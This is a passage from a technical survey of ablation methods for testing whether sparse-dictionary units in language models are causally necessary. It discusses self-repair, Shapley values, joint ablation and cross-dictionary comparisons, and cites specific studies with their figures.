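*The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) cites a finding by Engels and colleagues that a linear formula could predict about half of the reconstruction error vector, and over 90% of its length, from the activation vector. This shows that the error has structure, but not that it contains any particular concept. To test for a particular concept, an experimenter can remove the error from both runs and compare the results with and without the unit. If removing the unit has a much larger effect than it did with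 the error present, the error was probably compensating for the unit's removal.

Attention in earlier layers may also have copied the signal to other tokens before the experimenter removes it from one. Later attention heads can use those copies or bring the signal back to the original position. In a PCD, the same concept can appear in the lists of several tokens, and deleting it from one list leaves the others unchanged.

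The layer chosen for ablation can also matter. Henry tracked how seven concepts, including sentiment and negation, become separable across the layers of 35 models, and ran ablations on 16 of the models. In some models, the concept's direction persists through the later layers, and suppressing it has a similar effect at different depths. In others, the signal is concentrated around one depth, so ablating elsewhere may miss it. The results did not support Henry's prediction that ablation would work best in the middle of the region where a concept forms.

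### Repair by later layers

Later layers can also change their contributions after an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. Kevin Wang and colleagues described an early case in 2022, when they studied how GPT-2 Small completes the sentences about Mary and John. Three attention heads, called name movers, help write the correct name to the output. When the researchers removed them, other heads replaced much of their contribution. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect.

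Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair more systematically in 2024 and found more than one mechanism. Part of the effect came from LayerNorm, which rescales the activation vector to a standard size, so removing one large contribution enlarges the others. Another part came from a few neurons that normally counteract a signal and do so less when the signal is gone. They concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

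*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage backup heads mask in GPT-2 Small, using the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. Removing the three name movers lowered this margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding those backups at their original outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57. The full loss without the backups' response was therefore about 0.85, and ordinary ablation revealed only a third of it.

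To find backups that nobody has identified, Gong and colleagues measured each head's ablation effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 puts every known backup at the top, this ranking scored 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. Holding the LayerNorm scaling fixed raised the score to 0.98, which rules out rescaling as the main source of this response.

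The evidence is weaker beyond this example. In 12 tests covering four kinds of mechanism, Gong and colleagues compared their ranking of the heads with a separate measure of how much each head repaired. The two agreed in direction in 11 tests, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12, where 1 is perfect.

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the name movers fail. Ahmad and colleagues propose instead that the compensation comes from a fixed relationship that already exists in the intact model. They changed the dose λ applied to an upstream neuron or pair of neurons and measured how much a later component r contributed to the correct answer. The results roughly followed a straight line,

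E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ,

where own_r does not depend on the dose and γ_r is a fixed slope. If γ_r is negative, the component contributes more as the upstream signal gets weaker, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B opposed the correct answer in the intact model, with a contribution of −2.1. As the researchers weakened and then reversed the upstream signal, its contribution rose to +3.9.

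Of 81 later components tested in four language models, 52 were counterweights, 16 reinforced the upstream signal and 13 had no reliable slope. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the test could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

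The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. A counterweight only has to contribute more as the upstream signal shrinks, as the backup heads did when their contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. It does not have to oppose the answer in the intact model. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups' response increased gradually as more of the name movers were removed, which fits a fixed slope better than a switch. However, a good fit at a few doses does not exclude other smooth curves, and Ahmad and colleagues tested mainly one true-or-false task.

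None of these self-repair experiments removed a dictionary unit. Later layers respond to changes in the activation vector, whatever causes them, so self-repair could also follow the removal of a single unit. But removing one unit may change the vector much less than removing three attention heads, and these results do not show how large the response would be.

A test of causal necessity includes self-repair, because it lets the rest of the system run as usual. If later layers fully compensate for a removed unit, the unit is not necessary, even if it contributes a lot to the intact model's output. Self-repair hides that contribution, so to measure it the experimenter has to hold the later components at their original outputs, as Gong and colleagues did.

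### The subject model and the decoder

With a PCD, the right intervention depends on whether the experimenter wants to explain the subject model's text or the decoder's answer.

| What the experimenter changes | Output measured | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The activation vector inside the subject model | The subject model's text | Does the subject model need the signal? |
| A copy of the activation vector, before the encoder | The decoder's answer | Does the decoder need the signal, whichever units carry it? |
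| A pre-activation, before selection | The decoder's answer | Does the decoder need this unit if another can take its place? |
| A value in the code, after selection | The decoder's answer | Does the decoder need this entry in the list? |

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Huang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 50 harmful requests, which it refused, usually citing the user's safety. When they asked the decoder whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts and responsibility. Huang and colleagues treat this as corroborating evidence but acknowledge that it is difficult to test directly why Llama refused.

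The match is weak evidence even about the decoder. The concept was active in almost every case, but the decoder mentioned liability in only about half, so the concept's presence was not enough to produce that answer. The concept's description is also broad, covering full stops and references to future events.

The subject model may also use information that never reaches the decoder. On one type of jailbreak, giving the decoder the original activation vectors instead of the concept list more than tripled how often it recognised the harmful request. The activations therefore contained relevant information that the list of sixteen concepts had lost or obscured. Removing concepts from the list could not show whether Llama used that information.

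Huang and colleagues have better evidence in a case where Llama ranks 9.11 above 9.9. They asked the decoder which non-numerical concepts Llama was considering, and about 30% of its answers mentioned times and dates. Date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Meng and colleagues had already found that suppressing date-related neurons in Llama corrected such errors. That intervention supports the claim that Llama's mistake depends on a signal about dates, but it does not show that the decoder needed any particular date concept to give its answer.

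## Tests that remove or keep several units together

Ablating one unit at a time can miss units that stand in for each other, as units A and B did in the earlier example. Joint ablation removes such units together, which shows that the output depends on the pair. A keep-only test removes everything except a chosen set of units and checks whether the output stays the same. Restoration uses a corrupted run, in which the model processes an input that lacks the relevant detail. It replaces the values of chosen units in that run with their values from a normal run.

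These tests all compare the outputs that result from keeping different subsets of units. Here v(S) is the output when the units in S keep their values and the experimenter removes the other units under test.

### Equal credit for units with different roles

Suppose a system outputs 1 if it has unit 1, unit 2 or both, and 0 if it has neither. Removing only unit 1 changes the output by v(1,2) − v(2) = 1 − 1 = 0, and the same holds for unit 2, so neither unit is necessary for an output of 1, although each is sufficient. Removing both changes the output by 1 − 0 = 1.

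The pairwise interaction measures how far two units' effects depart from simple addition:

v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(neither) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

A negative interaction means that the units partly duplicate each other, and a positive one means that they do more together than separately.

The Shapley value, from game theory, is a unit's average contribution over all orders of adding the units. Whichever of units 1 and 2 is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each unit comes first in one of the two orders, so its Shapley value is (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2.

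Two other kinds of pair get the same values. In one, the output is 1 only if both units are present. In the other, each unit adds 1/2 to the output.

| | Either is enough | Both are required | Effects add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing one | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output when keeping only one | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Pairwise interaction | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

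Removing a unit with a Shapley value of 1/2 may destroy the output, halve it or leave it unchanged, because Shapley values divide the total effect among the units rather than measuring the effect of removing one. If any one of sixteen interchangeable units could support the whole output, each would get a value of only 1/16.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls these three arrangements OR, AND and ADDER gates, and proves which tests recover them. Corrupting parts of a normal run recovers complete AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates, because an OR gate still produces its output when only one member is corrupted. Restoring parts of a corrupted run recovers OR and ADDER gates but not AND gates, because restoring only one member of an AND gate has no effect. An experimenter who doesn't know the arrangement needs both tests.

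*MinShap* (2026), a Shapley-based framework for redundant features, applies the keep-only idea to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It sets every unit outside a set S to zero, decodes the result and measures how much the output changes when unit j joins S. The framework relies on null monotonicity, the condition that a unit that adds nothing to a small set also adds nothing to a larger set containing it. Interchangeable units satisfy this condition, but units that are required together do not. In an AND pair, for example, unit 1 adds nothing to the empty set but adds 1 to a set that already holds unit 2, so a search that discarded units after one null result would lose both. According to *MinShap*, approximate additivity should make the condition reasonable for SAEs, but leftover interactions can break it.

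Shapley scores also depend on which system's output they explain. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the units of a GPT-2 Small dictionary. They used SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, to score each unit's contribution to the classifier's prediction. They then increased each of 116 units inside GPT-2 and measured how far its output shifted between "awful" and "wonderful". The rank correlation between the size of a unit's score and the size of its effect was only 0.26 to 0.28, and the scores did not reliably predict the direction of the effect. Scores from three attribution methods correlated more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that they identify the units GPT-2 uses.

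### Sixteen units and 65,536 subsets

A code with k = 16 has 16 × 15/2 = 120 pairs and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 subsets. Testing every pair on one input takes little compute, but an exact Shapley calculation requires the output for every subset, so 1,000 inputs would take about 65 million runs. The 256 entries behind a prediction in the PCD's first training stage form 32,640 pairs and more than 10⁷⁷ subsets.

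Testing all the pairs may still not be enough. If three units are interchangeable, only removing all three changes the output. An experimenter can detect this without testing every triple by measuring each pair's interaction while varying which other units are present. The interaction between two of the interchangeable units is 0 when the third is present and −1 when it is absent.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, used random subsets to vary the background. For each prompt, they took the sixteen most active units at one layer and token position and drew 384 random subsets, keeping each unit with a probability of one half. They subtracted the contributions of the units not kept from the activation vector and left everything else in place, including the reconstruction error. They fitted two models to 256 of the subsets and tested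 them on the other 128. The first model added up the effects of single units, and the second also included a term for each of the 120 pairs.

Across three language models and six tasks, the additive model ranked the held-out subsets well, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding pairwise terms raised the average to 0.996 and helped in all 18 combinations of model and task. Pairwise terms worked better than an equal number of randomly chosen three-unit terms, so the improvement did not come only from having more terms to fit.

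These results can be compared with the interchangeable pair, whose four subsets have outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 1. The best additive model predicts 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.25, so every prediction is off by 0.25 and one third of the variance is unexplained. When Ma and colleagues tested subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the additive model typically left only about 2% unexplained, so full interchangeability among the sixteen units cannot account for much of the variation. The additive model left about 12% unexplained for random rotations of the same sixteen contributions, which span the same space and have the same sum. The dictionary's units therefore combined more additively than arbitrary directions did.

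However, units can be redundant even when the additive fit is good. A strong unit can dominate the ranking while two weaker ones duplicate each other. Units outside the top sixteen also stay active throughout, so if one of them backs up a selected unit, it could mask that unit's importance in every subset.

Additivity also depends on the intervention. Ma and colleagues used 1,400 exam questions to test 1,024 combinations of sixteen published steering directions, which researchers add to the activation vector to change a model's behaviour. The additive model reached a rank correlation of only 0.587, compared with 0.779 for the pairwise model, so predictions based on what each direction did alone would often have been wrong.

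### What each pattern of results supports

| Result | What follows | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one unit changes the output | The output needs that unit's contribution on the tested inputs | The replacement value adds no false information, and removing similar units does less |
| Removing each unit alone changes nothing, but removing the set does | The set is necessary although no single member is | The test can detect small single effects, and the joint effect exceeds that of matched sets |
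| Neither single nor joint removal changes the output | The output does not need the set while everything else remains | The same test detects a set that is known to matter |
| Keeping only the set preserves the output | The set is sufficient, given what else stayed in place | The removed units' replacement values carry no information about the input, and keeping nothing fails |

If removing one unit destroys an output, that does not show that the unit could produce the output alone. When an output needs two units together (an AND pair), removing either one destroys it.

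When single ablations have no visible effect but the joint one does, the units may be interchangeable, or they may have small effects that add up. Suppose nine units each contribute 2 percentage points to accuracy and the test can detect only changes above 5 points. Removing any one unit would appear to have no effect, and removing all nine would lower accuracy by 18 points, even though none of them is redundant. To show that the units replace one another, the experimenter has to find a joint effect larger than the sum of the single ones, on a measure that has not levelled off.

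If ablating the units together also has no effect, this shows only that the set is not necessary for the output, since something outside the set may be compensating.

Whether a keep-only test succeeds depends heavily on what the experimenter leaves in place. If they keep the reconstruction error, success shows only that the set is sufficient together with that error. The replacement values also matter, because a keep-only test removes far more than a single ablation does. In a PCD, keeping one concept leaves fifteen places empty, so the test may fail because the input is unfamiliar rather than because information is missing. Success also doesn't show that a set is necessary, since two separate sets can each be sufficient.

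### Finding a set worth testing

Since nobody can test every subset of a large dictionary, researchers first need a shortlist. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built one from gradients. They gave Pythia-70M pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and measured its preference for "are" over "is". To estimate the effect of swapping a unit's value a for its value on the other input, they used

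estimated effect = (gradient of the preference with respect to a) × (a_other − a_original).

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every unit in every layer. The estimate was accurate for most units but too low in the earliest layers, so they averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values. They kept the units and reconstruction errors whose estimated effects exceeded a threshold, and called the result a sparse feature circuit.

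Gradients can miss interchangeable units. Suppose the output is a₁ + a₂ but cannot exceed 1, and both values are 1. A small change in either value does nothing, so both gradients are zero and neither unit is shortlisted. Averaging the gradients along a path where both values shrink to zero together gives each unit 1/2, the same as its Shapley value. If only one value shrinks to zero, its average gradient is still zero.

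For the keep-only test, Marks and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit C with its average value and calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m(C) is the preference with only the circuit intact, m(M) is the full model's preference and m(∅) is the preference with everything replaced. Fewer than 100 units and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 individual neurons were needed for half of it. Removing just a few of the circuit's units or error terms eliminated the performance, even when the experimenters left all the reconstruction errors in place. It was thus easier to break the behaviour than to sustain it, as one would expect if several parts are required together. A circuit small enough to examine by hand, with 86 units and error terms, had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

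Gradients still seem to be a better guide than activity. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared them with linear probes, classifiers that predict a behaviour from the units' values. Among single-unit ablations that had any effect, gradients predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97% of cases and probes in 17 to 35%. Sets of units chosen by gradient also had larger average effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or probe weights.

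Greedy search builds a set step by step, keeping whatever helps most at each step. In *ReCBM*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to find sufficient sets in a concept bottleneck model, an image classifier that first predicts human-named concepts and then chooses a label from them. They ranked the concepts by how strongly the label depended on each one and how poorly the other concepts could reconstruct it. They then searched for a small set that preserved the model's performance when they marked all other concepts as unknown. They found such a set for 166 of 200 bird species, using an average of 8.4 of the 112 concepts. On test images, these sets separated each species from all others with a balanced accuracy of 97%.

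That figure is for sets of concepts given their true values rather than the values the model predicted. The model also has a module that infers unknown concepts from known ones, so a small set can be sufficient because the module fills in the concepts the experimenter removed. On an artificial dataset with 12 concepts, the search for a single set that worked for all classes had to keep all 12.

Changing a larger set of units or directions often has a larger effect, but not necessarily because the set captures the concept better. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) represented concepts in vision-language models with sets of word directions. To change a concept, Huang and Wang replaced the part of the activation vector along these directions with the corresponding part from another image. The effects generally grew as they added directions. A set of 15 directions for "bicycle"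 included "bike" and "road", and a set of 35 also included "gravel". Some of the added effect could therefore come from changing related concepts.

Another strategy is to choose, before training, where a network will represent a concept. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) used labels on under 0.1% of the training data to pull a chosen colour towards a fixed direction in small networks that reconstruct colours. The experimenters could then suppress that colour without searching for it. But other colours could still use the same direction, so zeroing the weights for the "red" direction also damaged cyan until the experimenters added a training term that kept other colours away from it. They have shown this only in networks with a few dimensions, so it is unclear whether anchoring would stop a large language model from storing a second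 copy of a concept elsewhere.

### Joint ablation in four in-context tasks

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether small sets of units help a model follow patterns given in its prompt. They used three dictionaries of about 65,000 units, all trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. The tasks were copying the word that followed an earlier sequence, assigning labels from trigger words, applying rules about made-up categories, and translating words.

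For each task and dictionary, the researchers selected units that were active on at least 90% of the examples and consistently active across prompt templates, which gave sets of 4 to 78 units. They removed each set at the last token of the prompt, kept the reconstruction error in place and measured accuracy on examples that the intact model had answered correctly, so the baseline was 100%. For comparison, they removed 20 random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly their units fired.

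The table gives the accuracy in percent after removing the selected set, with the average for the matched sets in brackets.

| Task | ReLU | Top-k | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7 (98.3) | 65.1 (95.7) | 64.3 (95.8) |
| Labels from trigger words | 76.5 (93.4) | 18.4 (93.6) | 19.9 (94.7) |
| Made-up rules | 71.3 (94.4) | 47.1 (95.7) | 17.9 (92.1) |
| Translation | 89.9 (98.7) | 72.9 (98.2) | 66.0 (97.5) |

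Removing the selected set lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations, by between 4.3 and 82.1 percentage points, and always by more than removing a matched set did on average. In the top-k dictionary, removing nine of about 65,000 units lowered accuracy on the trigger-word task by 81.6 points. Hoang and colleagues say that this does not mean each unit in a set is necessary. One of the nine could cause most of the drop, or all nine could contribute a little.

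### Whether removing enough units breaks anything

Removing enough of a network could make it fail at any task, whichever units are removed. Removing the matched sets lowered performance by between 1.3 and 7.9 points. Generic damage of this kind could explain a good part of the smallest result, in which removing the selected set lowered performance by 4.3 points and removing the matched sets lowered it by 1.7. It cannot explain a drop of 81.6 points when removing matched sets lowered performance by 6.4.

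In every combination, accuracy with the selected set removed was at least four standard deviations below the average for the matched sets, with the standard deviation measured across those sets. This comparison is more informative than the paper's p-values, which appear to compare each kind of ablation with the intact model rather than with each other.

Removing a selected set of units can change the activation vector more than removing a random set matched on number of units and activity. Suppose nine units each write a contribution of length 4. Removing all nine changes the vector by 4 × √9 = 12 if their directions are at right angles, and by 4 × 9 = 36 if they are parallel. Redundant units are more likely to be nearly parallel, so removing a matched random set may change the vector too little to be a fair comparison for the sets that joint ablation is meant to test. An experimenter can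 correct for this by also matching the length of the total change.

Matched controls also do not show what the removed units do. Units that fire on nearly every prompt might support something general, such as producing a well-formed next word, and removing them would then impair performance on many tasks. Checking for this requires measuring performance on unrelated tasks after the same ablation.

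An ablation that improves performance in a predicted way better answers the objection that removing units just damages the model, since generic damage would rarely have that effect. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. On balanced data, it identified the profession only 62% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time. After the researchers removed the units that a human judged to be about gender, accuracy on profession rose to 88.5% and the match with gender fell to 54%, close to chance.

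### Reproducing an ablation with another dictionary

If a set of units captures something the model uses, an ablation in an independently trained dictionary should be able to produce the same change as removing that set. Finding units with similar directions in both dictionaries doesn't show this, because each unit may cover only part of a concept and fire on different inputs from its match. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) therefore compares the effects of ablations directly in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into lists of vectors.

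Li trained five dictionaries from different random seeds in each of three settings and paired units across dictionaries by the similarity of their decoder directions. For each pair, Li removed the first unit, separately removed its partner from the other dictionary, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change. Li also tried replacing the partner with up to eight units chosen by greedy search, and with a weighted combination of all the units in the second dictionary.

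| Setting | One partner | Up to eight units | Weighted combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 304 | 345 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,058 | 1,104 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many units | 1,790 (70%) | 1,795 | 1,852 |

Each figure is the number of pairs, out of 2,560, that passed. None of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the partners among the trained units. No pairs passed with a dictionary whose directions stayed random, either.

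Allowing eight units instead of one added at most five passes. If dictionaries usually divided the same signal among different numbers of units, the larger sets should have helped much more. For units without a close partner, even the weighted combination produced at most 11 passes among the hundreds or thousands of such pairs in each setting. Many units therefore seem to make a change that the other dictionary cannot reproduce by removing its own units, which is a more serious problem than a signal spread over several units.

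The greedy search was limited because it chose units by how well they matched the first unit's contribution at the edited layer and could not adjust their strength. The dictionaries used a sparsity penalty instead of top-k selection and averaged up to 552 active units per token, so the proportions may differ for a top-k dictionary with sixteen active units. Passing the test shows only that two ablations change the output in nearly the same way, not that a unit is necessary for any particular task.

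Comparing what two units add at the edited layer takes much less compute than running the rest of the model, and it predicted the result correctly for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. But one pair that agreed closely at that layer kept failing at the output on new images. When an edit's final effect matters, Li recommends screening with the layer comparison first and then measuring the output itself.

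## Whether the strongest concept is causally necessary

A concept's activation strength measures only how high the encoder scored its unit. The unit's effect on the output also depends on what the rest of the system does with it, so the strongest concept may not be the one the output depends on. Readers will naturally assume it is, because concept lists come sorted by strength and an ablation takes at least one extra run of the model.

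### Strength, direction and sensitivity

Suppose a unit has the value z and the decoder direction d. Let y be the output of interest, such as the logit of one answer minus the logit of another, and let g be the gradient of y with respect to the activation vector. Removing the unit subtracts zd from that vector, so the first-order estimate of the drop in y is

drop ≈ z(g · d).

The factor g · d measures how sensitive the later layers are to a change in the unit's direction. In the five-unit example, the code holds unit 1 at 3.0 and unit 2 at 2.0. If the later layers compute y = 0.1x₁ + 1.5x₂, the gradient is (0.1, 1.5, 0), which gives these results:

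| Unit | Value | Sensitivity, g · d | Drop in y when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Unit 1 is at the top of the list, but unit 2 has ten times its effect. The estimate is exact here because y is a weighted sum. In a real network, the gradient changes as the unit's value falls, so an experimenter has to confirm the estimate by ablation.

A unit's value depends on an arbitrary scale. Doubling its encoder row and bias while halving its decoder direction leaves its contribution zd unchanged, but doubles its value and could move it to the top of the list. Many SAE designs avoid this by giving all decoder directions the same length. In the predictive concept decoder, the columns of M start at length one, but training can change their lengths. The order of the list may therefore differ from the order of the units' contributions to the decoder by size.

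The estimate also varies from one input to the next. If s = g · d is the sensitivity on each input, the average drop over many inputs is approximately

mean(z × s) = mean(z) × mean(s) + covariance(z, s).

Guo and colleagues prove an exact identity of this kind. For a substantial share of the units they selected, the covariance was larger than the other term. The covariance can also reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Suppose a unit has a value of 4 and a sensitivity of −1 on one input, and a value of 0 and a sensitivity of 3 on another. The averages are 2 and 1, and their product suggests that removing the unit lowers y by 2. But removing it raises y by 4 on the first input and does nothing on the second, so y rises by 2 on average.

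A unit's strong statistical association with a behaviour is also an unreliable guide to its causal importance. Guo and colleagues chose ten active units per task by the size of each unit's weight in a linear probe. These weights were typically more than a hundred times larger than the measured effect of a small push along the unit's direction.

### Selective units and strong units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) reported a similar result before researchers used concept dictionaries on language models. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, they ablated individual units in image classifiers. Some units were easy to interpret because they responded mainly to one class of image, but this selectivity was a poor guide to how much the network's accuracy depended on them.

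In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) drew a related distinction between input features, which respond to recognisable patterns in the text, and output features, which push the model's output in a recognisable direction. Few dictionary units scored highly on both measures, and steering worked two to three times better after the researchers filtered out units with low output scores. Units are usually named from the passages where they score highest, so their names describe only what they respond to. A unit named "legal contexts" may not make a model talk about law.

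There is also evidence that the strongest units matter causally, at least in groups. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tested five language models on questions that each model answered the same way with and without writing out its reasoning first. They found the SAE units that were active at the answer position both times, subtracted those units' contributions during the direct answer, and measured the drop in the answer's probability. Removing an equal number of the strongest units caused the largest drop, slightly more than removing the shared units. Removing random sets of other active units had almost no effect, even when the total change to the activation vector had the same length.

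Together, the strongest units therefore carried much of what the answer depended on. The single strongest unit may not have mattered, however, since a weaker unit in the group could account for most of the drop. Strength was also less informative in another comparison, where Wang and colleagues measured how closely the units' strengths matched between the two runs. When the match was above the median, an above-median causal effect was only about 8% more likely.

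### The legal concept in Llama's refusals

In the refusal case described earlier, a concept with a partly legal description was among the most active in 48 of 50 refusals, and the decoder cited legal liability about half the time. Huang and colleagues regard this agreement as independent evidence that legal concerns are present in Llama's activations, because a separate procedure generated the concept's description. For this case, they don't report ablating the concept or measuring how often it is active on harmless prompts.

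The figure of 48 out of 50 is hard to interpret without the same count for harmless prompts. If the concept were among the most active on 5% of harmless prompts, it would be about 19 times as common on the harmful ones, but if that rate were 90%, it would be only 1.07 times as common and almost useless for telling the two apart. The description suggests a high rate, because it begins with "tokens like '.'", and full stops appear in most prompts. With sixteen concepts per token, even a ten-token prompt has 160 places in which a broad concept could appear.

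Even if the legal concept were rarely active on harmless prompts, that would not show why Llama refuses. The harmful requests were about crimes such as robbing a bank or making counterfeit money, so the concept could reflect the subject of the request. A better comparison would include harmless questions about law, which Llama answers. If the concept is equally active on those, it probably tracks the subject and not the refusal.

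The concept's presence cannot explain why the decoder mentions liability in some cases and not in others. Its exact strength might, but Huang and colleagues do not report a comparison of its strength between the two groups of cases.

The decoder's mention of liability may also have come from something other than the legal concept. The decoder began as a copy of Llama and could recognise a dangerous request from other concepts, then supply a plausible reason for an AI system to refuse. The question may have encouraged this, because it asked only whether the model was concerned for the user or for itself. Deleting the legal concept from every token's list would test this directly. If the decoder mentioned liability just as often afterwards, the concept would not be necessary for its answer.

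### Dates and decimals

In the decimal case, Meng and colleagues corrected Llama's errors by suppressing date-related neurons. This changed the subject model's own behaviour in the way the date explanation predicts, which general damage would rarely do. The refusal case lacks this kind of evidence.

The decoder mentioned times and dates in only about 30% of its answers, but it mentioned liability in about 50% of its answers in the refusal case. A reader who judged the two explanations by frequency would trust the refusal explanation more, even though only the date explanation has support from an intervention.

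However, the intervention does not validate the whole concept list, because the neurons that Meng and colleagues suppressed are not units of Huang and colleagues' dictionary. The result therefore does not show whether the highest-ranked date concept captures the signal better than the second or third.

### Removing units for single words

Causal tests are easier when a unit has an obvious output to measure. Cho and colleagues ablated single-token units, which have such an output because each responds mainly to one word. They analysed 3.9 million units from published dictionaries for six language models. For the ablations, they selected units whose decoder directions pointed clearly towards the embedding of one word, the vector that represents the word at the model's input.

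In 178 of 208 layer tests, removing single-token units lowered their words' logits significantly more than removing matched controls did. The tests covered GemmaScope and LlamaScope, two published collections of dictionaries for Gemma and Llama models, and BatchTopK dictionaries from independent researchers. The table also gives the share of units whose word stayed within about twice its original rank after removal.

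| Model and dictionary | Layers with a significant drop | Median logit change | Words that kept their rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 98% |
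| DeepSeek-R1-8B, LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 96% |

Activation strength alone does little to determine a unit's effect on the word's logit. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing a control of similar strength changed the logit by a median of only −0.0012, about one three-hundredth of the effect of removing the single-token unit. Strength did matter among the single-token units. On Gemma-2-2B, even the weakest quarter had a clearly larger effect than the controls, and the difference grew with activation strength.

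Decoder direction explains part of the effect. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, Cho and colleagues also removed the other units whose decoder directions were closest to the word's embedding. Removing these controls lowered the word's logit by an average of 1.3, compared with 1.9 for the single-token units. The controls' directions were much less similar to the embedding than those of the single-token units, so a closer match might have narrowed the gap further. In layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, the corresponding figures were 0.04 and 0.48, so direction explained much less of the effect there.

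The measured output also limits what the study can show about necessity. A unit that detects "Manhattan" will usually fire when that word is already in the text and the model is predicting the next word. The recorded logit is the score for "Manhattan" as that next word, even though it may be an unlikely continuation. Removing the unit can therefore lower this score without changing what the model writes.

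### Reliable drops that change nothing

The median drop of 0.0024 logits in Gemma-2-2B is about 40 times the median for the controls, but still tiny. If a word had a probability of 50% and no other logit changed, this drop would lower its probability to 49.94%. The drop of 0.37 in Llama-3.1-8B would lower it to about 41%.

Effects this small can be significant because the test compares ranks. If the single-token units usually lower the logit more than the controls do, the test can give a very small p-value, whether the difference is 0.002 or 2. Across all the models, only 13% of the units for content nouns changed their word's logit by more than 0.1, compared with 58% of the units for numbers.

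The medians also hide large differences between layers. In the GemmaScope dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, the average drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last. Cho and colleagues conclude that removing a concept in a late layer affects the output directly, while removing one in an early layer mainly disrupts the layers that follow. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the largest average drop was 1.8 logits, in layer 1, and the drops in the last few layers were below 0.6.

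Removing a unit can substantially reduce the correct answer's margin without changing the model's answer. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) shows this in GPT-2 on sentences such as the one about Mary and John. Some dictionary units at layer 9 fire mainly when the correct answer is a particular name. Removing one of them lowered the margin between the correct name and the other name by an average of 0.67 logits on sentences where the answer was the name it responds to, and had almost no effect on other sentences. But when the experimenters removed fifteen such units together, GPT-2 still gave the correct name in 98% of cases.

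*From Correlation to Cause* attributes this to redundant pathways, but a simpler explanation may be enough. If the fifteen units respond most strongly to different names, then only one of them matters for any given sentence, and removing the other fourteen has no effect. Gong and colleagues measured an average margin of 2.57 logits on this kind of sentence, so a loss of 0.67 would usually leave the correct name well ahead. To test for redundancy, the experimenter would have to remove several units that encode the same name.

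### Why the dictionary families differ

Cho and colleagues describe the LlamaScope units as locally redundant because 96 to 98% of their words kept their rank, compared with 62 to 71% for GemmaScope on the Gemma-2 models. But removing the LlamaScope units for Llama-3.1-8B also caused by far the largest median drop in the final logit. Both results are possible because the rank was measured immediately after the removal and the logit at the final output. The rank measure also misses large changes at low ranks, since a word that falls from 4,000th place to 7,000th counts as having kept its rank.

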